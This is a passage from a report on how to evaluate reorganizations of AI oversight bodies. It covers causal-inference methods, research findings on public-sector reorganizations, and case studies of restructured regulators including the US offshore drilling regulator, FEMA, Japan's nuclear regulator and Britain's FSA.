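Six of the ten days saved came from a stage that the reorganization changed, and four came from software that the body could have bought without reorganizing. Difference-in-differences gave an effect of five days. The estimates of six and five days rely on different assumptions, so their rough agreement is more persuasive than either estimate alone.

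Something other than the reorganization may explain the six-day difference. The later report may have been shorter, or the clearing department less busy. A log showing that clearance used to wait about six days for the second signature would be strong evidence that removing that signature caused the difference. If the signature usually came within an hour, something else must have caused the difference.

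It also helps to work out how each finding would have been handled under the other structure. For a new finding, the evaluator can identify who would have received it under the old rules and whether that person could have ordered a fix. The evaluator can ask the officials who held those posts, preferably without telling them what happened. Their answers are guesses, but they are better than general opinions about the old structure because they concern a specific file. If the new superior approved a fix that the old one would also have approved, the reorganization made no difference to that decision, even if the new structure worked well.

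One pair of decisions may be unrepresentative, and people defending the reorganization will prefer a pair that makes it look good. The evaluator should choose which decisions to compare by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking the first three serious findings of each year.

### Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis is used to assess only whether the reorganization was one of the causes of a result. The evaluator starts with a theory of change, a step-by-step account of how the reorganization was supposed to work. The theory might be that moving testers closer to officials removes a clearance step, so reports arrive sooner and developers therefore fix flaws sooner. The evaluator then gathers evidence on each step and on other possible influences, writes up the case for a contribution, and collects more evidence where that case is weak.

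According to *Magenta Book Annex A*, a claim of contribution is reasonable if the theory is plausible, the reorganizers made the changes it called for, the expected results followed in order, and the evaluator has assessed the other influences. Suppose reports arrive ten days sooner but developers take as long as before to fix flaws. The reorganization may have contributed to faster reporting, but the evaluator could not reasonably claim that it contributed to safer models, because the next expected result did not follow.

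ILAC's 2008 brief *Contribution Analysis* sets out the method and recommends it for programmes that offer little scope for experiment, which include most reorganizations. The method gives no precise effect size and no definitive proof. It can also turn into storytelling, since almost any reorganization has a plausible theory behind it and some later event that seems to confirm it. The World Bank group's *Quality Guidance for Contribution Analysis in Practice* acknowledges that practice has become more varied and that people are unsure how to judge its quality. A simple precaution is to have someone else build the best case for a rival explanation, such as the larger budget, with as much time and access to the files as the main evaluator had.

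### Predictions written down in advance

All these methods are more convincing if the evaluator commits to an analysis plan before seeing the results. The *Magenta Book*, the main volume of the UK guidance, recommends publishing an evaluation's questions, design and planned analysis beforehand. Evaluators may change the plan later if they explain why. Abadie notes that they can also publish synthetic-control weights before the change being evaluated takes place, so that nobody can pick the comparators that give the most favorable result.

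Predictions can also provide evidence in a single case if people who disagree make different ones. Suppose supporters of a reorganization give a 60% chance that reporting time will be 32 days or less in the second year. Sceptics, who expect the reorganization to do nothing, give it 15%. The time turns out to be 30 days. That result was four times as likely on the supporters' view, so someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should now give the supporters' view an 80% chance of being right. If both groups had given it 60%, the same result would not have favored either view.

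The sceptics' forecast is the more valuable one because it estimates what would have happened without the reorganization before anyone knows the outcome. The sceptics should therefore allow for changes already on their way, such as new software or a budget increase. Predictions of how the reorganization will produce a saving are also useful, because supporters might correctly predict the size of the saving but expect it to come from clearance when it actually comes from faster drafting.

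### Choosing a method

The choice depends mostly on what data exist, and the table starts with the least.

| Data available | Method to use | Main thing that could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One figure before and one after | None that estimates an effect; report the change and trace a few decisions | Any of the biases described above |
| Case files and people willing to talk, but few figures | Process tracing | Missing records, or a rival cause nobody considered |
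| Evidence of several causes acting together | Contribution analysis | A good story that no evidence could have disproved |
| A long series for the body and a clear start date, but no comparator | Interrupted time series | Something else happened at the same time |
| Figures before and after for the body and a comparator, with several earlier periods | Difference-in-differences, with a range for unequal trends | The trends would have diverged anyway |
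| About 20 or more earlier periods for both | Difference-in-differences, ranked against past differences | The usual size of the differences has changed |
| A long series for the body and many comparators | Synthetic control with a placebo test | Poor match, or fewer than 19 comparators for a 0.05 threshold |

If the reorganization hasn't happened yet, the evaluator should write down predictions and start collecting monthly figures now for the body and every plausible comparator. This takes little effort and can move a case several rows down the table.

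Before using any of the statistical methods, the evaluator should work out the smallest effect they could detect with the data. If a body's reporting time normally varies by eight days from year to year, a single before-and-after comparison is unlikely to detect a five-day effect, and the evaluator's time would be better spent reading case files. For most AI oversight bodies today, the practical choice is probably to use difference-in-differences with one or two imperfect comparators, report the result as a range, and carefully trace several decisions.

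## What statistical studies of public-sector reorganizations have found

Results from past reorganizations give an evaluator a starting expectation, which matters most when there is little data on the current one. The better studies mostly find little or no average effect on costs and services, with large differences between places. Some evidence also indicates that staff suffer when one reorganization quickly follows another. Most of this research concerns bodies that buy goods or deliver services, so only some of it applies to oversight.

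### A neglected question

People inside government have long complained that nobody checks what reorganizations achieve. Alan Balutis, who helped create two US agencies and abolish two others, wrote in 2019 in Nextgov's *10 Things to Know About Government Reorganizations* that "almost no one has asked" what difference past reorganizations made. He said anyone who tried to track the promised savings was dealing with "funny money".

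*The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019) describes a review by Pollitt and Dan of more than 500 studies of management reform in Europe. Only about a fifth of the studies were empirical, and few of those could separate cause from correlation. Most measured changes in internal processes, such as whether an organization had adopted performance targets, and gave much less coverage to what it produced or achieved.

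Varriale (2023), in *Three Essays on the Politics of Reorganization and Public Management*, reviewed 122 articles published between 1975 and 2022 and noted that researchers have recently put more effort into measuring the effects of reorganizations than into explaining why they happen. But researchers disagree about what counts as a reorganization. Some include the abolition of a body, while others treat it separately, so an average across studies may mix very different changes.

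Studies still show little about how reorganizations affect the quality of public-sector work. *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Effectiveness* (Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew, 2021) reported that there was "almost no knowledge" of how a local government's size affects the effectiveness of its services. Most researchers had studied spending instead, because they lacked good indicators of effectiveness.

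### Creating separate agencies

Many governments have moved work from ministries to semi-independent agencies, on the theory that managers do better work when they have more freedom and have to answer for their results.

Cingolani and Fazekas tested whether such agencies get better prices than the rest of central government. They collected about 750,000 contracts from Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom for 2006 to 2016, including about 14,000 that 99 agencies had awarded. They paired agency contracts with similar ones from other central government bodies in the same country, matching them on product type, value, year and other characteristics. Their main measure was the discount the winning bidder gave on the reference price, which is typically the most the government is willing to pay.

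The agencies got an average discount of 9.4%, compared with 6.6% for the matched contracts, a difference of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.9). The results for each country look very different from this average.

| Country | Matched pairs | Extra discount, in points (95% interval) | Change in bidders per contract | Change in days to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 357 | 0.3 (−2.5 to 3.1) | +2.1 | +48 |
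| Germany | 1,220 | −0.8 (−2.7 to 1.0) | −0.5 | No clear change |
| Spain | 1,207 | 7.3 (6.0 to 8.6) | +0.6 | −29 |

(The number of pairs is for the discount. The other two measures use different numbers of contracts.)

Weighting the three discounts by number of pairs gives 2.8 points again, so the whole average gain comes from Spain. Citing the average to support a new British agency would therefore mean relying on Spanish contracts. In Britain, the agencies attracted more bidders but took 48 days longer to choose one, with no clear gain in price.

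Cingolani and Fazekas suggest that agencies do best where the government has also adopted other business-style management reforms. That fits Germany, where such reforms were limited, but does not easily fit the other two countries. In the ranking they use, the United Kingdom had gone furthest with these reforms, and Spain, which had reversed many of its own, had gone the least far. Part of the explanation may be that Spain closed many of its new agencies, some before they had started work. If the weakest closed first, they would have contributed few contracts to the data.

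The study also compares agencies with other bodies, rather than the same body before and after it gained independence, so some of the agencies may already have been better buyers before they became independent. The estimate leaves out the cost of setting up the agencies.

Other research on agencies is just as mixed. Cingolani and Fazekas cite a 20-country comparison by Overman and van Thiel in which governments with more agencies mostly performed worse, including on value for money. Dan reviewed the European evidence in 2014 and found better processes and more attention to results, but 46% of the studies raised concerns about fragmentation, coordination or stability.

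### Merging organizations

Some of the best evidence on mergers comes from Denmark, where a national reform in 2007 merged municipalities whose populations fell below a threshold. This helps with the common problem that organizations that choose to merge may differ from those that don't. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and colleagues (2016), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure*, used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect on spending and found no overall change. Losses in some areas offset savings in others, and for most services size made no difference. The mergers also had significant transition costs, so they may well have lost money overall.

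Services could have improved even though budgets did not change. Blom-Hansen and colleagues (2021) checked this for public schools and found that reorganization had no systematic effect on how well schools performed. Schools are only one service, but they are a useful test because outsiders can measure their results.

The Danish reform also shows that people can react to a reorganization before it begins. Varriale reports research finding that municipalities overspent shortly before merging because their future partners would share the cost. The last year before the merger would therefore be a misleading baseline.

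Varriale's study covers mergers of Italy's local health agencies between 2011 and 2017. The number of agencies fell from more than 600 in 1992 to 101 in 2019. She compared merged agencies with ones that had not merged, or had not merged yet, and interviewed 20 managers.

She found no evidence of savings on medical supplies, other goods or administrative staff, and total staff costs seem to have risen in the year of the merger. One year later, the merged agencies had more avoidable hospitalizations, which are hospital stays for conditions that good outpatient care should have dealt with earlier. Her summary also mentions a rise in hospital deaths, but her main analysis doesn't show one. The rise appears only when she excludes Lombardy, where the reform differed because the new agencies stopped providing care themselves.

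As a check, Varriale replaced the real merger dates with false ones, and the effects disappeared, as they should if the mergers caused them. But she tested many outcomes, so one or two could look significant by chance. Her estimates also cover only the year of the merger and the year after, which may be too soon for savings to appear.

The interviews help explain why the savings were missing. Many agencies had already been buying supplies together, so merging them added little bargaining power. Managers could choose not to replace some people who left, but they couldn't dismiss surplus staff. The new agencies also had to pay to harmonize salaries and adapt buildings.

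Mergers also made one of the health agencies' performance indicators much less meaningful. Agencies track how many of their patients go to another agency for treatment, because they have to pay for that treatment. After two agencies merge, patients who travel between their areas no longer count, so the figure improves even if everyone goes to the same hospital as before.

Results vary across countries. According to Varriale's review, mergers of German counties and districts did not reduce total or administrative costs, and they lowered political participation. Swiss municipal mergers were more successful, with better services and more professional staff. Counties in China's Guangdong province tried to reduce conflict between departments by combining them into "super-departments." A difference-in-differences comparison of 25 counties from 2009 to 2012 showed a small, temporary gain in citizens'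 satisfaction with public services. Satisfaction is only loosely related to service quality, since people may also respond to publicity about a reform.

### Repeated reorganization

Staff usually settle down after a reorganization, but the next one may begin before they do. In *Are public organizations suffering from repetitive change injury?*, Wynen, Verhoest and Kleizen tested whether the harm from repeated reorganizations accumulates. They compared the reorganization histories of 34 public organizations in Flanders, Belgium, with their absence rates between 2012 and 2016. Absence rose significantly in organizations that went through a series of major changes, and it seemed to rise more when the changes came in quick succession.

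Absence rates are useful here because they come from personnel records rather than from asking people how they feel about a reform. But a troubled organization may have both high absence and frequent reorganizations without one causing the other. Absence rates also don't directly measure whether the work got worse.

The same research group has used Australian and Norwegian data to study other effects. On the University of Antwerp's *Repetitive reform* page, Wynen, Verhoest and colleagues report that repeated change made organizational cultures less favourable to innovation and led to more "defensive silence", in which employees keep concerns to themselves for their own protection. The page also lists an effect on how much attention staff pay to political signals, which increased according to the underlying paper. According to the page, research on repeated reform is still limited.

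Even one change may affect people's health. *Organizational Change and Employee Stress* tracked prescriptions for stress-related medicines among 92,860 employees of 1,517 large Danish organizations. The risk of receiving these medicines rose significantly in organizations that changed. The sample is far larger than the Flemish one but isn't limited to public bodies.

### Consultants' success rates

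Consultants often say that fewer than a quarter of reorganizations succeed. The figure comes from McKinsey, which advises companies on how to reorganize. According to McKinsey's *Getting organizational redesign right*, another 44% stall after they start, and a third fail to meet their objectives or improve performance.

McKinsey's *The secrets of successful organizational redesigns* surveyed executives who had been through a redesign and asked whether it had succeeded. Their answers are opinions about their own companies and can't show what would have happened without the redesign. Only 1% reported success where leaders had been slightly or not at all aligned on the objectives, compared with 49% where leaders had been fully aligned. Agreement among leaders probably helps, but people who know that a redesign failed may also be more likely to remember disagreements.

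The success rate also depends heavily on the question, and it matters who answers. In the survey for McKinsey's *Taking organizational redesigns from plan to practice*, most respondents at publicly traded companies said that their redesign had increased shareholder value, but only 8% of respondents who had been through a redesign had one that met a stricter definition of success. BCG, another consulting firm, put the share of successes at just under half, also from a survey. Business Chief's *Bain & Co* reports a survey in which 88% of leaders thought redesigns would meet all expectations, but only 36% of employees did.

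These caveats can disappear when others repeat the figure. MITRE, a non-profit that advises the US government, published *Beyond Organizational Restructuring* in 2017 as a guide for new leaders of federal agencies. The guide presents McKinsey's figure as something that research "shows", without mentioning that the research was a survey of executives.

Heidari-Robinson's firm, which specializes in reorganizations, analysed 2,200 of them, including 86 in government institutions (*Subjecting Donald Trump's War against the Administrative State to Management Science*, 2017). The government reorganizations took more than 14 months on average, and the disruption reduced performance in three quarters of them. Heidari-Robinson reports that only 10% of reorganizations that last over a year succeed, and that most successful ones take less than six months.

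If the 86 cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the three-quarters figure would be about 66% to 84%. But a consultancy's cases are unlikely to be a random sample, and the firm has a commercial interest in showing that reorganizations are hard to get right. The reorganizations that failed could also have taken longer because they were going badly, in which case a six-month deadline would not necessarily have helped.

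The consultants' figures are therefore a poor guide to how often oversight improves. The claim that performance commonly drops during a transition is more believable because it fits the independent evidence on staff stress and absence.

### Timing and conditions

It is hard to say when an evaluator should expect benefits. In the study by Cingolani and Fazekas, agencies less than six years old got discounts 2.0 points larger than comparable government bodies did, while older agencies got discounts 5.2 points larger. Agencies may need years to build expertise, or the better ones may survive longer. Cingolani and Fazekas also describe a ten-year study of 13 agencies in Québec, where efficiency kept improving, but more slowly each year. In Guangdong, however, the gain came early and faded.

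An evaluator who measures only once could miss a late benefit or mistake a temporary benefit for a lasting one. Measuring after one, three and six years would guard against both errors. Britain's AI institute is about three years old, so it has not yet reached the age at which the European agencies had their largest advantage. If a government restructures an institute every two years, no structure will last long enough to reach that age.

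Reorganizations seem more likely to help when they remove a specific obstacle or duplication. The clearest saving from the Danish mergers was in administration. An earlier study by Blom-Hansen and two colleagues found that administrative costs per resident had fallen. The Italian agencies that already bought supplies together had less to gain. If two AI testing teams are going to merge so that they can share tools, an evaluator should first check whether they already do, because the merger can't add a benefit they already have.

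A body's accountability for its results may matter more than its independence. Cingolani and Fazekas cite a study by Kim and Cho of 44 government agencies in Korea. It found that more freedom over staff and money was associated with worse performance, and performance assessment with better performance. The Korean data came partly from interviews with civil servants, so they are weaker evidence than contract prices.

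### How far this applies to oversight

The findings about staff probably carry over best to AI oversight bodies. Testers can become anxious or leave during a merger, just as nurses or tax officials can. Defensive silence may do more damage in an oversight body than elsewhere, because the body may fail at its main purpose if a tester keeps quiet about a worrying result. Staff who pay closer attention to political signals could also become more responsive to elected leaders, which is often desirable in a ministry but could bias a body that is supposed to report unwelcome facts.

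The findings on costs are much less relevant. Cutting the US centre's $10 million budget by a tenth would save $1 million a year, but that would not be worth it if the centre then missed a serious flaw. A merger that saved nothing could still be worthwhile if it helped testers find more flaws.

The case for semi-independent agencies also depends on being able to observe results. An agency's superiors can see the price of the office furniture it buys, but they can't easily see what a testing institute missed when it reports that a model is safe. Giving such an institute more freedom without testing what it catches puts only half of the theory into practice.

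Of the outcomes in these studies, avoidable hospitalizations are the closest to a measure of oversight, because each one is a problem that someone could have dealt with earlier. They rose after the Italian mergers, and the agencies' accounts would not have shown the increase. This is one result from one country, but it is a good reason to examine both missed problems and the budget after a merger.

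Small numbers make the same kind of analysis much harder for AI bodies. Cingolani and Fazekas had 2,784 matched pairs of contracts, which gave their overall estimate a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so with 40 pairs and equally variable data it would be:

1.06 × √(2,784 ÷ 40) ≈ 8.8 points

The US centre had completed roughly 40 evaluations in total by May 2026. With a sample that small, the margin of error would be so wide that the interval would include zero even for an effect as large as Spain's 7.3 points. A finding of "no significant effect" at an AI institute would therefore be much weaker evidence of no effect than the same finding for Danish municipalities.

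### Using the evidence as a starting point

An evaluator can reasonably start by expecting a reorganization to cause some disruption in the first year but have little lasting effect on detection, with a real chance of a larger change in either direction. The evaluator can then combine this expectation with the results of the case.

Suppose the evaluator expects no change on average but thinks that the effects of reorganizations on detection rates typically vary by about 10 points either way (a standard deviation of 10). In the earlier example with 20 planted faults in each round, the body's detection rate rose from 60% to 80%, with a standard error of about 14 points. If both the expectation and the error follow a bell curve, the best estimate of the true change is:

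20 × 10² ÷ (10² + 14²) ≈ 7 points

The best estimate is less than half the observed rise because the test was small and large effects are uncommon under the starting assumption. With 80 faults in each round, the standard error would be about 7 points, and the same observed rise would give a best estimate of about 13 points.

The assumed variation of 10 points is a judgement, because studies of prices and municipal spending can't show how much detection rates vary. Assuming 20 points would give an estimate of about 13 points even from the smaller test. The evaluator should therefore choose the figure before seeing the results, explain the choice, and show how the estimate changes under other reasonable assumptions.

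## Four regulators restructured after failures

Governments restructured the US offshore drilling regulator, the US disaster agency, Japan's nuclear regulator and Britain's financial regulator after something went badly wrong. All four were meant to prevent disasters or limit the damage, which makes them closer to AI oversight than most of the bodies in the statistical studies. Each time, new rules, money, staff or public attention arrived along with the new structure, so it is hard to tell what the structure itself added.

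### The US offshore drilling regulator

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and the well released about 5 million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated the rig's safety. It also sold drilling leases to oil companies and collected royalties on what they produced.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar called these "three distinct and conflicting missions". The argument was that stopping unsafe drilling also reduces production, and with it the revenue the same agency has to collect. Government investigators had also found that staff in one district office accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from the companies they oversaw.

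Salazar ordered the breakup a month after the explosion. A separate revenue office took over the royalties in October 2010. A year later the department divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE).

BSEE's early record was poor. According to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016), BSEE was still investigating accidents under policies written before the spill more than four years after it opened. One of those policies assigned the search for accident trends to a board that no longer operated. BSEE had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. It had paid a consultant to assess its oversight and then to design enforcement tools, but hadn't acted on the assessment or the designs.

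BSEE had also undone part of the reform. In 2011 its regional environmental staff began reporting to headquarters, so that regional managers could not put oil production ahead of environmental concerns. In February 2015 the staff went back to reporting to the regional directors, and GAO found no explanation for the change in the bureau's planning documents.

In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government programmes. It removed it in 2021, after BSEE's director had led a programme of more than 180 actions, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. An evaluator in 2016 would therefore have reached a different verdict from one in 2021. Both verdicts are mainly about management, though, and serious gaps in enforcement remained even after the later one. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* reports that more than 2,700 wells and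 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue to be plugged or removed as of June 2023.

There is less evidence about safety itself. The National Academies' *Advancing Understanding of Offshore Oil and Gas Systemic Risk* (2023) judged that the industry was managing the risk of catastrophe considerably better than in 2010, but it relied on expert judgement because there was too little trend data to estimate that risk. Figures on fires and leaks were generally low but varied a lot from year to year, with no clear trend.

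The committee credited the improvement to mandatory safety-management systems, stricter rules on controlling wells, better data and training, and BSEE's practice of focusing inspections on the riskiest sites. Only the last depended on how BSEE worked, and a combined agency could have done it too.

The timing also suggests that the split was not essential. The National Academies' *Changes in Offshore Safety Since 2010* (2023) calls the safety-management rule potentially the most significant reform after the spill, and BSEE's predecessor issued it before BSEE existed. MMS had argued for such systems for many years, but they probably lacked political attention until the spill.

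### Carrigan's case against the usual diagnosis

In his dissertation *Structured to Fail?*, which he later developed into a 2017 book, Carrigan (2012) argues that combining revenue collection with regulation was not the main reason MMS regulated weakly. He begins with evidence that favours the usual view. Using the White House budget office's performance ratings of a broad set of federal agencies, he finds that regulators with other major duties did worse at meeting their goals.

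The standard explanation is that conflicting goals confuse the staff. Carrigan tested this with a survey of how clearly federal employees understood how their work related to their agency's goals. Controlling for this understanding shrank the performance gap by only 14%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the work itself, because governments sometimes combine tasks that need close coordination. Splitting such an agency doesn't remove that need, and the two halves then have to coordinate across a boundary.

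The gap between the two kinds of agency is therefore a poor estimate of what splitting an agency would achieve. Similarly, a hospital may have the worst results because it treats the sickest patients, and dividing those patients between two hospitals wouldn't make them healthier.

Revenue and safety work were already largely separate within MMS. In 2008, 69% of the agency's engineers and investigators worked in Louisiana and 5% in Colorado, while 56% of its accounting and budget staff worked in Colorado and fewer than 1% in Louisiana. The two divisions struggled to share production data. Critics noted that the offshore division could keep some lease money, but this came only from rents on leases that were not yet producing, and Congress fixed the amount in advance, so approving more drilling would not have increased the division's budget.

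Carrigan also reasons that if revenue had crowded out safety, revenue collection should have been going well. Yet between 1986 and 2009 GAO published 34 reports mainly about problems on the revenue side, and seven mainly about the offshore side. This is weaker evidence than the staffing figures, because a neglected safety programme can escape criticism when nobody is examining it, and Congress had largely stopped examining this one. Regulation was a subject in 21 congressional hearings with MMS staff between 1982 and 1993, but only two between 1994 and 2009.

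Carrigan thinks that loss of interest is a large part of the explanation. From the mid-1990s, presidents, Congress and much of the public wanted more offshore oil. In 1997, MMS won an award from the vice-president's office, partly for its efforts to "become customer focused". A 2006 law gave the agency one year to offer 8.3 million acres for leasing. Spills were low, and less than three weeks before the explosion President Obama said that "oil rigs today generally don't cause spills." Carrigan doubts that a separate safety regulator under the same pressure would have behaved very differently.

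His argument is strongest on revenue. He accepts that putting leasing and safety in the same division created the conditions for conflict. The budgets for leasing and for evaluating oil resources each grew by about 3.7% a year between 1996 and 2009, while the regulatory budget grew by 2.3%. Politicians set those budgets, so the difference supports his emphasis on politics. It doesn't show that a safety agency with its own director would have been equally compliant.

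The government created MMS in 1982 to fix poor coordination between two agencies that had shared the work, whose disputes and delays had helped companies take oil without paying for it. In July 2026 it used a similar argument to merge leasing and safety again. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, cites duplicated management and the burden of coordinating two bureaus. It keeps revenue separate, although Carrigan's evidence suggests that this separation mattered least for safety. Separating leasing from safety, which the order reverses, had the more plausible benefit.

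The department says in the order that reviews of the disaster blamed companies' operational failures, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The National Academies describe those reviews differently, reporting that all the independent studies focused on failures of management, organization and regulation. The companies' mistakes and the regulator's weakness could both have contributed, so blaming the companies doesn't settle how to organize the regulator.

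If inspections get worse after the merger, the cause could be the merger, staff cuts or extra work. The administration proposes to cut the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office. The new agency also has to take on leasing for seabed minerals. Without these other changes, the merger could have been a useful test, since it changes the structure and leaves the safety rules in force. The order asks for a report within a year on safety and inspection measures, but it sets no target for accidents.

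Separating revenue from safety therefore probably did little to prevent another blowout. Separating leasing from safety may have helped by giving one agency a clear safety mission, but nobody has measured the effect, and the new rules probably did more. The split also left BSEE with weak fines. In 2016 they ran from $5,000 to $40,000 a day per violation, while hiring the Deepwater Horizon had cost about half a million dollars a day.

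### The US disaster agency

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinates disaster relief and is not mainly a regulator, but its history shows how a merger can weaken a safety function. The government created the Department of Homeland Security after failing to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was not FEMA's job. It had concluded that too many separate agencies shared responsibility for domestic security. In March 2003 FEMA, until then an independent agency whose director reported to the president, became one of 22 bodies merged into the new department.

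The department moved grants for disaster preparedness to an office focused on terrorism, and in 2005 it decided to move FEMA's remaining preparedness work too. Experienced people left, and when Hurricane Katrina struck that August, 15% to 20% of FEMA's posts were vacant. Well over a thousand people died, and federal help reached New Orleans late and in disorder.

Congressional investigators found failures of leadership, communication and planning at every level of government. They also criticized the separation of preparedness from response. Officials who plan with a state before a storm learn whom to call and what the state lacks, and that knowledge is much less useful if different officials handle the response.

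Some members of Congress wanted to make FEMA independent again, but a law passed in October 2006 kept it in the Department of Homeland Security. The law returned most of FEMA's preparedness work and limited the department's power to take functions away. It also made FEMA's head the president's principal adviser on emergency management, required that person to have relevant experience, and let FEMA send help in some emergencies before a state asked for it. The rules on experience and early help are not structural, and either could have improved disaster response without the other changes.

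FEMA's next major tests gave conflicting results. Before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, it moved staff and supplies into position early, and its response got much better reviews than the one to Katrina. In 2017, FEMA had the same basic structure but struggled badly after Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico, where an earlier storm had used up most of the stock in its warehouse. GAO found that at the peak of that year's deployments, more than half of FEMA's staff were in roles that FEMA's own system did not rate them as qualified for.

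Independence hadn't guaranteed success either. FEMA was independent when it failed after Hurricane Andrew in 1992. It stayed independent and improved markedly from 1993 under James Lee Witt, a director with emergency management experience.

The best comparison is the Coast Guard, which moved into the same department on the same day. It rescued more than 33,000 people after Katrina and was one of the few federal bodies to emerge with a better reputation. The 2002 law that created the department required the department to keep the Coast Guard's functions intact, while FEMA had much weaker protection. The comparison isn't exact, because the Coast Guard had its own boats and crews and could act without waiting for a state's request, whereas FEMA mostly coordinates other people's work. But it suggests that joining a large department did less harm than losing functions and staff after joining.

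The merger probably made FEMA's response to Katrina worse, mainly by taking preparedness work away from the agency and making experienced people less willing to stay. It is unclear how much worse, since the storm would have overwhelmed a stronger agency too. The 2006 law repaired some of the damage, but FEMA's results in 2012 and 2017 depended heavily on staff, supplies and where the disasters struck.

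### Japan's nuclear regulator

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated the plant's safety, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012 a Japanese parliamentary commission concluded that the disaster was man-made and that the industry had captured its regulators, who had come to serve the companies they were supposed to control.

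The conflict was more direct than at MMS. Officials could move between promoting nuclear power and regulating it during their careers, and deciding to close a plant would have embarrassed their own ministry. Carrigan points out that the U.S. Congress had dealt with the same complaint in 1974 by breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

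In August 2011 the Japanese government planned to merge the agency with an advisory commission and put the new body under the environment ministry. Parliament gave the new body more independence than the government had planned. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, which opened in September 2012, is attached to that ministry for administrative purposes, but its five commissioners make decisions independently. Parliament also restricted the return of the authority's staff to ministries that promote nuclear power.

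The authority had powers that its predecessor lacked. It could apply new safety standards to existing reactors, and the law now required plants to prepare for severe accidents, which had been largely voluntary. In 2014 it absorbed a technical organization with several hundred specialists. But most of its original staff came from the old agency, so its structure changed more than its personnel did.

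The UN-linked International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of foreign regulators to review the authority in January 2016. They praised its independence and openness but found that inspections were too rigid and that inspectors needed freer access to plants and better training. Japan changed the law in 2017. A follow-up team found substantial progress in January 2020. The new inspection system began that April, more than seven years after the authority opened.

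Peer review is useful, but the praise for independence in 2016 would be weak evidence on its own, because a similar review had approved of the arrangement that failed. An IAEA team visited Japan in 2007, four years before the meltdowns, and found the legal framework comprehensive. It judged the old agency effectively independent of the ministry's promotional side, although it recommended clarifying the agency's role.

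The authority's decisions are better evidence, because it has refused companies what they wanted at considerable cost to them. In 2021 it barred Tokyo Electric, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, from operating another of its plants because of security lapses, and kept the ban in place for more than two years. In November 2024 it formally rejected a reactor restart application for the first time, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the site.

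The old agency and the new authority also both reviewed two reactors at the Ohi plant. The government allowed them to restart in July 2012 after the old agency had approved the results of computer-based safety tests. The owner applied to the new authority a year later, and that review took almost four years. The case suggests that the old system would have treated the plant differently, although a slower decision is not necessarily safer and the new authority was applying tougher standards.

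Comparisons with foreign regulators are of limited help. In March 2012, the US nuclear regulator ordered plants to prepare for disasters like Fukushima without being reorganized, so new requirements don't always need a new body. But the United States had separated the promotion of nuclear power from safety regulation decades earlier, so we can't infer from its example what Japan's old agency would have done.

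Here the new structure probably helped, because it removed a direct conflict of interest and gave regulators enough independence to refuse a restart. The new powers were also essential, since the authority would have had little to enforce if it could not impose modern standards on old plants. Political pressure has since returned. In February 2023 the authority approved a change that allowed some reactors to run for longer than 60 years, and one of its five commissioners publicly voted against it. An evaluator can at least see that objection, which would have been much less likely to become public inside a ministry.

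### Britain's financial regulator

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised both the soundness of British banks and how financial firms treated their customers. In September 2007 customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in the first run on a British bank since the 19th century. A year later the government had to rescue much larger banks, putting £45.5 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) alone.

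The FSA's own reviews found that it had assigned too few people to risky banks, not questioned their plans enough, and given too much attention to the treatment of customers. Ministers also blamed the division of responsibility among the FSA, the Treasury and the Bank of England, which left it unclear who should act when the whole financial system was in danger.

In April 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two bodies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. A new committee at the Bank watches for risks to the financial system as a whole.

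By then the FSA had already changed substantially. From 2008 it had put more staff on large banks and questioned them more aggressively, and in 2012 it had divided its own supervisors into two groups to match the coming split. International rules were also forcing banks to hold much more capital to absorb losses. Britain later made large banks separate their ordinary banking from riskier activities and made senior managers personally accountable for failures in their areas.

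British banks have been much more resilient since the split, and they kept lending through the pandemic. But they also held more capital, which would have helped them whoever their supervisor was. A good comparison would need a similar country that adopted the same capital rules but kept a single regulator, and even then the two countries' banks would differ.

Australia and the Netherlands both divided supervision in roughly this way years before the financial crisis. Australia's large banks came through the crisis without government capital, while the Dutch government had to nationalize one large bank and inject €10 billion into another. Differences between the two countries' banks and economies mattered more than the supervisory structure they shared.

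The United States drew partly opposite lessons from the same crisis. Carrigan describes a 2010 congressional hearing at which critics said that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a conflict of interest because it both set monetary policy and supervised banks. Its defenders argued that close contact with banks made it better at both jobs, and Congress let it keep supervision. Britain moved bank supervision into its central bank. Both countries set up a specialist body to protect consumers.

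A specialist body can still miss problems in its own field. London Capital & Finance, a British firm that sold risky bonds to ordinary savers, collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. An independent investigation reported in December 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively. Staff had received warnings but did not act on them properly. The FCA was not responsible for banks' soundness, so a conflict with that duty can't explain the failure. It failed because staff were poorly trained, handled information badly, and habitually looked only at the part of a firm's business that needed a licence.

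The split probably helped regulators keep their attention on banks' soundness, but there is no convincing estimate of how much. Its effect on consumer protection is even less certain. The FSA's internal changes before 2013 suggest it could have achieved some of the same benefits without closing.

### Comparing the cases

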